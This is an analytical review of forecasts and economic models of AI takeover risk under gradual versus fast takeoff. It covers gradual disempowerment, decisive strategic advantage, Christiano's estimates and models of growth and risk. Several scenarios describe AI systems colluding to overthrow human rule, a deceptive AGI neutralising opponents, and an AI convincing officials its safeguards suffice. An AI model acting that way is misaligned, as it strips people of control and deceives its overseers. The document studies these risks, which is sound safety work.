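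Companies need workers, who then have money to spend. In the United States, labour's share of output stayed around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Cultures need living members, so beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed response to the paper, calls the point about culture great and agrees that the constraint would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete.

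If AI did all this work instead, institutions could neglect people and still thrive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and with automated police it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing orders.

Growth could hide the shift of work from people to AI while it was happening. In a hypothetical economy, for example, output doubles three times as AI does a growing share of the work.

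| | Start | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Total wages | 60 | 70 | 80 | 64 |

Workers are a third richer after output has doubled twice, although their share of it has fallen by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

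If each doubling takes four years, wages start falling only after eight years. But if growth keeps accelerating, the three doublings could take four years, two years and one year, which is still a gradual takeoff by Christiano's test. Wages would then rise for six years and fall during the seventh. Anyone who waited for wages to fall before acting would have almost none of the extra time that a gradual takeoff is supposed to provide.

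Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well, perhaps on welfare payments or investments, but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. The paper objects that this would give the state enormous power over people who depend on it, at a time when it no longer depends on them. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion. Redistribution might still work, but it would make it more important for people to keep control of the government.

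### When a small lead is enough

In the last three accounts, people in general gradually lose power. Kokotajlo's post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that a gradual takeoff could also let one group seize power, in response to people who thought this possible only after a sudden jump. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

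He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology had probably been enough for one side to overpower another. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years, or even four months, would do the same. Companies quite often have leads that long.

The time that world output takes to double gives a rough measure of the pace.

| Time for output to double | Progress in a three-year lead, in years at today's pace |
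|---|---|
| 25 years, as today | 3 |
| 4 years | 19 |
| 1 year | 75 |

On this measure, if output doubles in four years, a three-year lead falls short of Kokotajlo's 30 years, and the leader would need nearly five years. The required lead shrinks to about two and a half years if output doubles every two years, and to little more than one year if it doubles annually. The technology that decides wars could also improve much faster than output as a whole.

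The argument assumes that the leader stays three years ahead as everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo realised a few months later that this was a mistake, and explained why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). Suppose each project discovers ten ideas a year, and the leader is three years ahead because it has kept 30 ideas secret. Then progress becomes ten times faster. The assumption holds if the projects share nothing. The follower then stays three years behind, as one car stays three seconds behind another when both accelerate identically onto a motorway, and the gap grows to 300 ideas.

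But if most of the new progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the leader stays little more than 30 ideas ahead, and the follower can now catch up in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to keep ten times as many secrets. Kokotajlo compared this shared progress to a strong wind pushing both cars.

He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that widely shared progress makes a decisive advantage less likely. He still thought such an advantage would probably be possible if a single company did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought a decisive advantage was more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying and leaks may not speed up as much as AI research.

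Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that gained control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns, not one that fought the United States. The company's own AI systems would probably have gained control of it first. By January 2021 he thought the most plausible catastrophe was a version of Christiano's second route, in which powerful AI systems join together to overthrow human rule.

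### Christiano's estimates

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for several bad outcomes. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Chance | How the total breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build, 7% by AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
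| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% anything else, such as a permanent dystopia |

Takeover accounts for less than half of the 46%. He also thought a takeover might leave most people alive. He warned readers not to take the figures too seriously, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

None of these estimates assumes a gradual takeoff, but they can imply a minimum risk for one. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 46% and thinks a gradual takeoff is 70% likely. Even if every other future ended in catastrophe, those futures would account for only 30 of the 46 percentage points. The other 16 would have to come from gradual takeoffs, which would therefore carry a risk of at least about 23%. The 22% estimate for takeover alone implies no such minimum, because the 30% of futures without a gradual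 takeoff could account for all of it.

In an interview reported by Futurism, Christiano gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. His idea of gradual change was also quite fast. Contrasting his view with Yudkowsky's, he said he imagined something like a year's transition from AI being "a pretty big deal" to accelerating change.

He has since become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). On 9 November he began the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and that even the American president could not stop them.

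*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the full lecture, in which Christiano said that no model could supply a reliable number. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the chance would be much lower, because he did not expect development to go at full speed, but he still considered the risk exceptionally high with realistic government action.

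These later warnings concern a very rapid change. On a podcast that month, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and he saw very little chance of a smooth transition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His 2019 essay and 2023 estimates are therefore better evidence of how dangerous he thinks a gradual takeoff would be, and they show that he never treated what he called slow takeoff as safe.

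### Time to change course

A common reply is that people will resist losing control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts include the feedback that worsens the loss of control but omit the feedback that could slow or stop it. People organise, strike, vote and sometimes rebel, and he thinks it would be historically unusual for a society to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He doesn't promise that opposition would go smoothly, and the expectation of very powerful AI might itself cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

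How much a gradual takeoff helps depends on what produces these corrections. If people have a 20% chance each year of recognising the problem and fixing it, their chance of success is 93% over three four-year doublings and 49% over three one-year doublings. But they may learn mainly from the failures that occur as AI spreads, and each doubling may bring the same number of failures however long it takes. If so, and the chance is 20% per doubling, success over three doublings is 49% likely at either speed. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the chance falls as people lose influence, so the early years of a gradual takeoff help more than the late ones.

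### Owners and voters

Another reply is that people would still own the companies, and that humanity would become a class of investors, living comfortably on the profits of an economy to which it contributed almost nothing. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* sets out and disputes this argument, but treats the outcome as possible and perhaps close to the best one from a purely human point of view.

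Owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. An 80,000 Hours interview about gradual disempowerment discusses kings who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. People might likewise officially own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but have no part in running it. It is uncertain whether the machines would respect their property, but doing so would take only a small share of the economy's output. If the economy were a thousand times larger, a thousandth of its output would equal everything the world produces now.

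The comparison with kings supports the gradual view less than it seems to. The English and French monarchies lost much of their power through violent revolutions, and later kings had those examples in mind when they gave up power. A similar history with AI would include at least one open takeover, which people elsewhere might anticipate.

Voters may keep some power too. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so a government can get part of its income from natural resources and still answer to its citizens. But Norway's government still needs its people to work, serve in the army and staff its offices. AI could end that need, and no democracy has yet governed citizens whose labor it didn't need.

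### Losing control without catastrophe

Some of these outcomes might not count as existential catastrophes. Barnett, replying in January 2025 to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is more convincing for someone who cares equally about AI and human minds than for someone who cares mainly about humanity's future.

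Under Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe has occurred if humanity has permanently lost most of its potential. A blog that Scott Alexander quotes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the best case as a richer, more unequal and almost unchanging Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can affect the wider world. Kulveit and colleagues would call that an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct the economy's resources to its own ends.

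In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that he often thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, and guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation. That estimate includes partial losses, such as a mediocre future, so it isn't comparable with a 20% chance of catastrophe.

The definition of existential catastrophe can change the apparent benefit of a gradual takeoff more than any of the mechanisms above. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 45% in a fast takeoff, all of it from violent takeovers, and at 40% in a gradual one, including 15 percentage points for peaceful but permanent loss of control. The same forecast makes a gradual takeoff five points safer if she counts the peaceful cases as existential catastrophes, and 20 points safer if she doesn't.

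## The view that faster growth can lower total risk

Most of the arguments so far treat a gradual takeoff as safer than a fast one, even if only slightly. Some economists have argued that faster growth can lower total risk, because slower growth keeps people in an already dangerous period for longer. Their models mostly describe technology in general over decades or centuries, so their reasoning may not apply to a takeoff in which output doubles in one year or four.

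### Dangerous years and dangerous steps

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with every year people spend in a dangerous situation, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals. Step risk comes from a particular transition, such as turning on the first superintelligent AI, however long the preparations take.

Suppose the world faces a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year until advanced AI arrives and ends the danger. Over 40 years the total risk is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Over 10 years it is only about 10%. But the faster path might also make the transition itself more dangerous. If q is the extra one-off risk on the faster path, the two paths are equally safe when

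0.99^10 × (1 − q) = 0.99^40

This gives q = 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. The faster path is safer only if it adds less step risk than that.

The break-even point depends on how many dangerous years the faster path avoids. Getting AI in 10 years instead of 40 avoids 30 of them, but doubling output in one year instead of four avoids only three.

| Yearly risk | Break-even step risk, 30 years avoided | Break-even step risk, 3 years avoided |
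|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | 96% | 27% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's risk at about 0.1% a year in their main illustration. At that rate, a fast takeoff is safer than a gradual one only if it adds less than 0.3 percentage points of step risk. In the 2020 poll, the gap between the two was about ten percentage points. Dangers like nuclear war may be a reason to want AI decades sooner, but they give little reason to prefer a fast takeoff.

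The case for speed is much stronger if the takeoff is very dangerous, perhaps because rival states fear being overtaken. If the risk of catastrophe during takeoff is 10% a year, avoiding three years of it would justify up to 27% of extra step risk. But this argument holds only if the danger ends when the takeoff does. Finishing early doesn't help much if AI systems are still misaligned afterward.

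*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Bostrom's distinction to an AI laboratory. Running the current model creates state risk, and training a stronger one creates step risk. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if they use the extra time to learn how to make AI less dangerous. Gan measures this knowledge by how many times it halves the hazard. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk, halving the hazard twice at every stage would reduce the risk to 29%.

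### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year in a world that has so far avoided one. In their simplest model, it depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level and so lowers the total risk. Stopping progress forever makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk will eventually produce one if it continues indefinitely.

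This helps only if the hazard rate falls towards zero at high levels of technology. Otherwise nobody survives in the long run at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason why it might fall. The hazard rate is

δ = kA^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, measured by the consumption it makes possible, and x is the fraction of that consumption people choose to enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky way of making something or paying to detect new diseases. The constant k sets the overall level of danger, α measures how quickly technology adds to it, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it.

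In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend the entire gain on safety, they consume as much as before and x falls by half. The hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)^2, so it halves. People can lower the hazard this way, without consuming less, whenever β is greater than α. If β is less than α, they can keep the hazard from rising only by consuming less than before.

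People also have to want to spend money on safety. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ, where γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly people get less out of additional wealth. As people grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and have at least as much to lose if civilisation ends. A planner weighing these effects will at first accept new dangers in return for higher living standards, and later give up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

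In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the hazard rate either stops falling or falls so slowly that catastrophe is still certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is within the usual range of estimates. With technology growing by 2% a year, humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

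That benefit is small, and larger ones take a long time to arrive. The hazard rate in the illustration keeps rising for another 25 years. In the long run, it halves with every five doublings of technology. Each halving would take about 170 years at 2% growth, 20 years if technology doubled every four years, and five years if it doubled every year. Rapid growth could make the world safe much sooner if safety policy kept up.

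### When progress itself is the danger

Much of the risk from AI probably comes from developing it, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, raised to the power ζ (zeta). If safety policy stays the same, making progress m times as fast multiplies the cumulative hazard over a given amount of technological progress by m^(ζ−1).

Shortening the doubling time from four years to one makes progress four times as fast. Suppose the same technological advances carry a 20% risk at the slower speed.

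| ζ | Risk at the slower speed | Risk at four times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 20% | 59% |

When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk. When it is 1, each new technology adds the same danger however quickly it follows the last. Above 1, new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together, perhaps because nobody has time to check one before the next appears. People who fear a sudden jump in AI are in effect assuming that ζ is well above 1.

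Faster progress also prompts people to take more precautions, so a good policy response can raise the value of ζ above which speed becomes harmful. In this model, the threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 with the illustration's numbers. But the higher threshold applies only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which is still 25 years away in the illustration.

The higher threshold also requires precautions that protect against many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Unlike safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy, this works equally well no matter how many risky experiments are under way. A general method for aligning AI might be like the monitoring, whereas developers might have to repeat months of testing for each new model.

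State risk and step risk can also balance. Suppose a doubling of output carries a state risk of one percentage point for each year it takes, plus a step risk of four points divided by the number of years. The total risk is about 5% for a one-year doubling (1 + 4), 4% for a two-year doubling (2 + 2) and 5% for a four-year doubling (4 + 1). The two-year doubling is the safest of the three, and the one-year and four-year doublings in Christiano's test are equally dangerous.

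The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper makes the same point in general terms. Its abstract says the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took this to mean that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe. But it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Even if some growth is safer than none, an economy that doubles in one year is not necessarily safer than one that doubles in four.

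### What the critics dispute

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, in which risk depended on how much people consumed. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thought the most worrying risks probably came from technology instead, so the model gave little reason to expect them to fall. The later version makes risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

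Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting the hazard to fall assumes that safety policy is optimal. A planner acting for all of humanity would count everyone who might die, but a company racing its competitors has much less reason to. They acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophe. There are many estimates of γ from ordinary economic behaviour, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the values of α and β partly to make the illustration clear.

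Another difficulty is that growth may not speed up everything equally. In one of their own examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)^2, where A is the level of dangerous technology and t is time in years. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. This may be the closest of their examples to a fast takeoff, because AI could speed up its own development without speeding up legislation or international negotiations.

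A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* points out that people might be fairly safe now but face a period of very high risk if growth continues. In that case, halting growth might be better than going through that period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would reply that halting growth carries its own yearly risk, which adds up over enough centuries. But people could also pause for ten years and then continue.

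### How much risk the growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for the wealth AI could bring. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year people use it. He made up the 1% figure to show how the trade-off works.

Americans currently value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. In the model, they should keep using AI until that figure reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that they should continue for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction reaches 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%,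 they shouldn't start for either value of γ.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt AI. He calculates the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

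The acceptable risk falls sharply as curvature rises, because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the greatest possible well-being in the model, so even infinite wealth could raise that well-being by only a sixth. Going from 10% growth to an instant, infinite boom therefore raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points.

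The prospect of longer lives justifies accepting much more risk, since cutting the death rate and avoiding extinction both save lives. But this is a reason to want medical advances, which could come with either a fast or a gradual takeoff. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree. Someone who cares about future generations for their own sake might accept less risk.

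None of these figures is an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Jones's first model also doesn't favour speed, because the risk comes with each proportional gain in technology, however quickly it happens. If AI delivered the same 55-fold increase in four years instead of 40, the chance of extinction would still be 33%.

### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend this approach to several kinds of AI catastrophe. They give separate probabilities to four events:

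- p1: AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people arrives.
- p2: AI takes over the important decisions.
- p3: its goals are misaligned from the start.
- p4: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

The risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If each probability is 50%, the total risk is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner use "takeover" more broadly than most of the forecasters discussed earlier, including cases where people willingly hand decisions to well-aligned AI. They think growth can explode only after such a takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. In the example above, the risk given a takeover is 75%. Someone who accepted their assumptions would therefore forecast a very high risk if explosive growth occurs, even without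 believing that growth itself was dangerous.

They describe several ways things could go wrong after a takeover. The AI might not care about people at all, or it might pursue a goal that leaves out something they need, such as fresh water. The AI might also count something deadly as good for them. Growth could have side effects that slowly become lethal, or the AI could simply stop working after people had come to depend on it.

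In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, γ is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and the discount rate is 3%, meaning that a benefit counts 3% less for each year it is delayed. People should then accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, they should accept it only if it were at least 196 years away. If γ is 1 instead, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises to 45%.

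The 0.28% is so far below Jones's figures mainly because the two models place different values on life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With γ at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If Growiec and Prettner's model used Jones's value, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence about how much risk people should tolerate.

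Faster growth again raises the acceptable risk only slightly in absolute terms. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, raising growth after the takeover from 5% to 30% a year increases it from 0.11% to 0.28%.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

The overhang argument gives another reason not to delay AI. If companies stop improving AI but chip factories keep running, unused computing power accumulates. When development resumes, progress could be much more abrupt than without the pause. People who make this argument may agree that a fast takeoff is dangerous, and want development to continue now so that it stays gradual later.

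Gan models how large the effect could be. Computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a one-year pause. Without the pause, a full-speed takeoff, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, would take 18 months. If quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research, a laboratory that waits a year and then devotes the usual share of its computing power to making AI more capable completes the takeoff in about 11 months. It finishes five months later than it would have without the pause, so more than half of the one-year delay disappears.

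The reply is that the laboratory doesn't have to use the extra computing power this way. At full speed, half of its computing power goes into making AI more capable. After a year's wait, it could follow the original 18-month path with only an eighth of its computing power and use much of the rest for safety research. In Gan's main scenario, learning first and then using the spare computing power for safety cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

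The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The 8% assumes that safety research is productive enough to make the plan work, but nobody has measured how productive it is. Under the plan, customers would also lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years.

A bigger problem is getting laboratories to keep restraining themselves after the pause. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people would leave such a large opportunity unused for long. A country that pauses alone could also lose its lead, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a leader can wait before a follower overtakes it. An agreement that ends on a fixed date, with no limits afterwards, could produce the jump that supporters of the overhang argument fear. Limiting how quickly developers can resume would avoid much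 of that jump.

The overhang might also be smaller than in Gan's model, where computing power keeps growing at the same rate whatever laboratories do. Investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres if companies couldn't train better models, though they would still want some to run existing models.

### Jumps, learning and control

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk model, the safest takeoff is an instantaneous jump in technology, because the world spends no time at the levels it skips and so faces no risk there. Yudkowsky and others who fear a jump believe almost the opposite, because people could have learned from the weaker systems they skipped. The model leaves out this learning, since the danger at each level depends only on technology and on how much people currently give up for safety.

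Jones leaves out learning as well, and says it might be best to delay AI until safety research has reduced the risk. Neither he nor Growiec and Prettner model a jump in capability. They mainly ask whether to build AI and how different growth rates compare afterwards, and they assume a one-off risk that doesn't depend on how abruptly AI arrives. Gan's model includes safety research and a loss of human control, but it has AI improving smoothly.

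When Trammell and Aschenbrenner include safety policy chosen by a planner, that planner can always respond to danger by buying more safety. Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which nobody can, because AI runs the economy with fixed goals and ignores the growing side effects. They let the hazard rate rise with the logarithm of consumption, multiplied by a constant ε. If consumption starts at its minimum level and grows at rate g, humanity's expected survival time is

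√(π / (2εg))

Faster growth now shortens the time people have left. If ε is 0.001, they can expect to survive about 125 years at 10% growth and 63 years at 40%.

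## The view that world output is the wrong thing to condition on

Most people who hold the views described so far can accept growth in world output as a rough measure of takeoff speed, though they disagree about how much that speed matters. Daniel Kokotajlo rejects this measure in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), arguing that people may already have lost their chance to prevent a catastrophe by the time output accelerates. If so, a forecaster who asks how dangerous a gradual takeoff would be may be considering a period that starts too late.

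### Three premises

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. It may come years before any visible damage.
2. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and the acceleration of output. Fusion power or space mining might also cause a boom, but he thought this very unlikely within twenty years.
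3. The AI capabilities that lead to the point of no return may differ from those that lead to a boom, and each may take a different amount of time to have its effect.

Either event could therefore come first, perhaps by years. Anyone who expects them to happen at about the same time has to show that they depend on closely related capabilities and that the two delays are similar. Kokotajlo originally thought it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come first. In a later review of his own essay, he called this probable and said that most of the risk from AI lies in such futures.

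The delays can matter more than the order in which the capabilities arrive. Suppose AI able to transform the economy appears in 2030, but businesses need five years to adopt it. AI able to take over appears in 2032 and needs one year to secure its position. The point of no return then comes in 2033, two years before the economic boom.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a takeover might need less time or less ability than an economic boom. AI may find politics or war easier than running a whole economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day could guide a political faction, but it can't replace millions of workers until it is cheaper than they are. If an AI's makers used a flawed safety method, it may not have to seize power openly, only to help convince officials that the method worked, which many respected people will already believe.

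Some of his scenarios don't require an AI with aims of its own. A company that dismisses the risk could use AI to win the public argument about it, or persuasive AI could make it much harder for societies to think clearly about anything.

He also argues that if the important skills all arrive together, AI will go from doing little to doing everything, and growth figures will give no useful warning. If the skills arrive separately, he sees no particular reason for the economically useful ones to come before the dangerous ones.

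Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks other societies could do little to change that. Yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700 in the countries that mattered. The United Kingdom's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

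### When the growth test gives the wrong answer

Kokotajlo would instead define a slow takeoff by five conditions that hold before the first potential point of no return. There are warning shots, the leading AIs differ from one another, many people are alarmed, several projects are near the front, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He expects these conditions to be only loosely correlated with Christiano's test, and describes two futures in which one is met without the other.

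In one scenario, all five conditions hold. Weaker AI is very profitable and everyone is worried, but new technology takes years to spread. Output is still growing by 3% a year when a deceptive AGI neutralises its opponents. Growth later jumps to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between, so the takeoff counts as fast even though people had plenty of warning.

In the other, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI. At $10,000 per hour of thought, the AI is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, perhaps by persuading officials that its safeguards are sufficient. The point of no return passes soon afterwards. The AI still has to get more computing power and overcome the restrictions on it, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.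 This counts as a gradual takeoff, even though the slow growth comes too late to help anyone.

Futures like this raise the forecast for a gradual takeoff. A forecaster might think that in 30% of gradual takeoffs people have passed the point of no return before growth picks up, and that the risk in the other 70% is 10%. Her answer would be 37% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10%), which happens to match the average in the 2020 poll. Thirty of those 37 percentage points would come from events before growth picked up.

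### A chain of conditions

Yudkowsky doubts that output will ever double over four years in the way Christiano's test requires. During the 2021 debates on takeoff, one participant set out a model of his view. For a gradual takeoff to happen,

- AI that can cause such growth must be possible before the world ends;
- that AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years;
- nobody may reach superintelligence by another route in that time;
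- researchers must choose to build the economically useful AI first;
- people must use it to pursue a wide variety of large economic gains;
- regulators must let them.

The participant thought Yudkowsky would therefore put the probability far below 30%. Another participant guessed he would give 5% to a gradual takeoff, 80% to a fast one and 15% to something else. In the model, a one-year doubling also had to follow at some point, but a takeoff can count as gradual without one.

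If each of the six conditions has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all six hold is 12%. But the conditions may have a common cause. Very useful AI would attract huge investments, and the investors would push for wide adoption and friendlier laws. If the first condition has a 70% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 54%. Listing the conditions separately makes it harder to overlook one, but the conclusion depends on how likely each is once the earlier ones hold.

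The first condition requires the world to survive long enough to see the boom. Veedrac made the same point about the 2020 poll. In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. That future is a fast takeoff if world output includes what the machines produce afterward, and no boom at all if it doesn't.

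### Why output can lag behind capability

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a lag is that laws and institutions already prevent much of the growth that technology allows. Countries could become far richer by opening their borders and letting people build more houses, but they don't, and he expects them to stop AI from building houses too. He also pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day. An AI that did it in an hour would make little difference, because nearly all the delay comes afterwards. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the similar possibility that governments will keep AI from transforming housing and medicine. It suggests a separate term for a world with very strong AI tools that aren't making everybody rich.

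Even where the law allows new technology, firms need time to reorganise around it. Economists who have studied the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer argue that growth can slow at first, because businesses pay for the change before they benefit from it. People also have to build the factories and robots that make the products AI designs.

Developers may keep their best systems to themselves. Yudkowsky expects the AI that ends the world to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which rival powers hoard most of the best AI research. A laboratory that uses its strongest model only to build the next one adds little to measured output, however much it could earn by selling access to that model.

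Statisticians can also miss part of a boom. Suppose households spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things whose cost stays the same. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the original basket costs 55% of what it used to, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the same income still buys only about twice as much, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do hardly changes the result. In practice statisticians update the basket as people change what they buy, and their choice of method could determine whether measured output has doubled.

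Forecasters on the Metaculus question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* estimated the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 25%. In early 2025 the median of 63 forecasters was 4.0 years, with an interquartile range of −1.9 to 14.8. If positive numbers mean that the boom comes after AGI, as the long upper tail suggests, these forecasters expected a lag of several years but saw about a one-in-four chance that the boom would come at least two years before AGI.

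### What growth in 2026 shows

By late 2026 leading AI systems can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. But the world economy is growing at an ordinary pace. According to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast on 4 December that world output would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years. Growth was 3.5% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026), so it has slowed slightly.

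| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| World output, 2026 (forecast) | 3.2% |
| US output, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% |
| US productivity, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Yearly growth needed to double output in four years | 19% |

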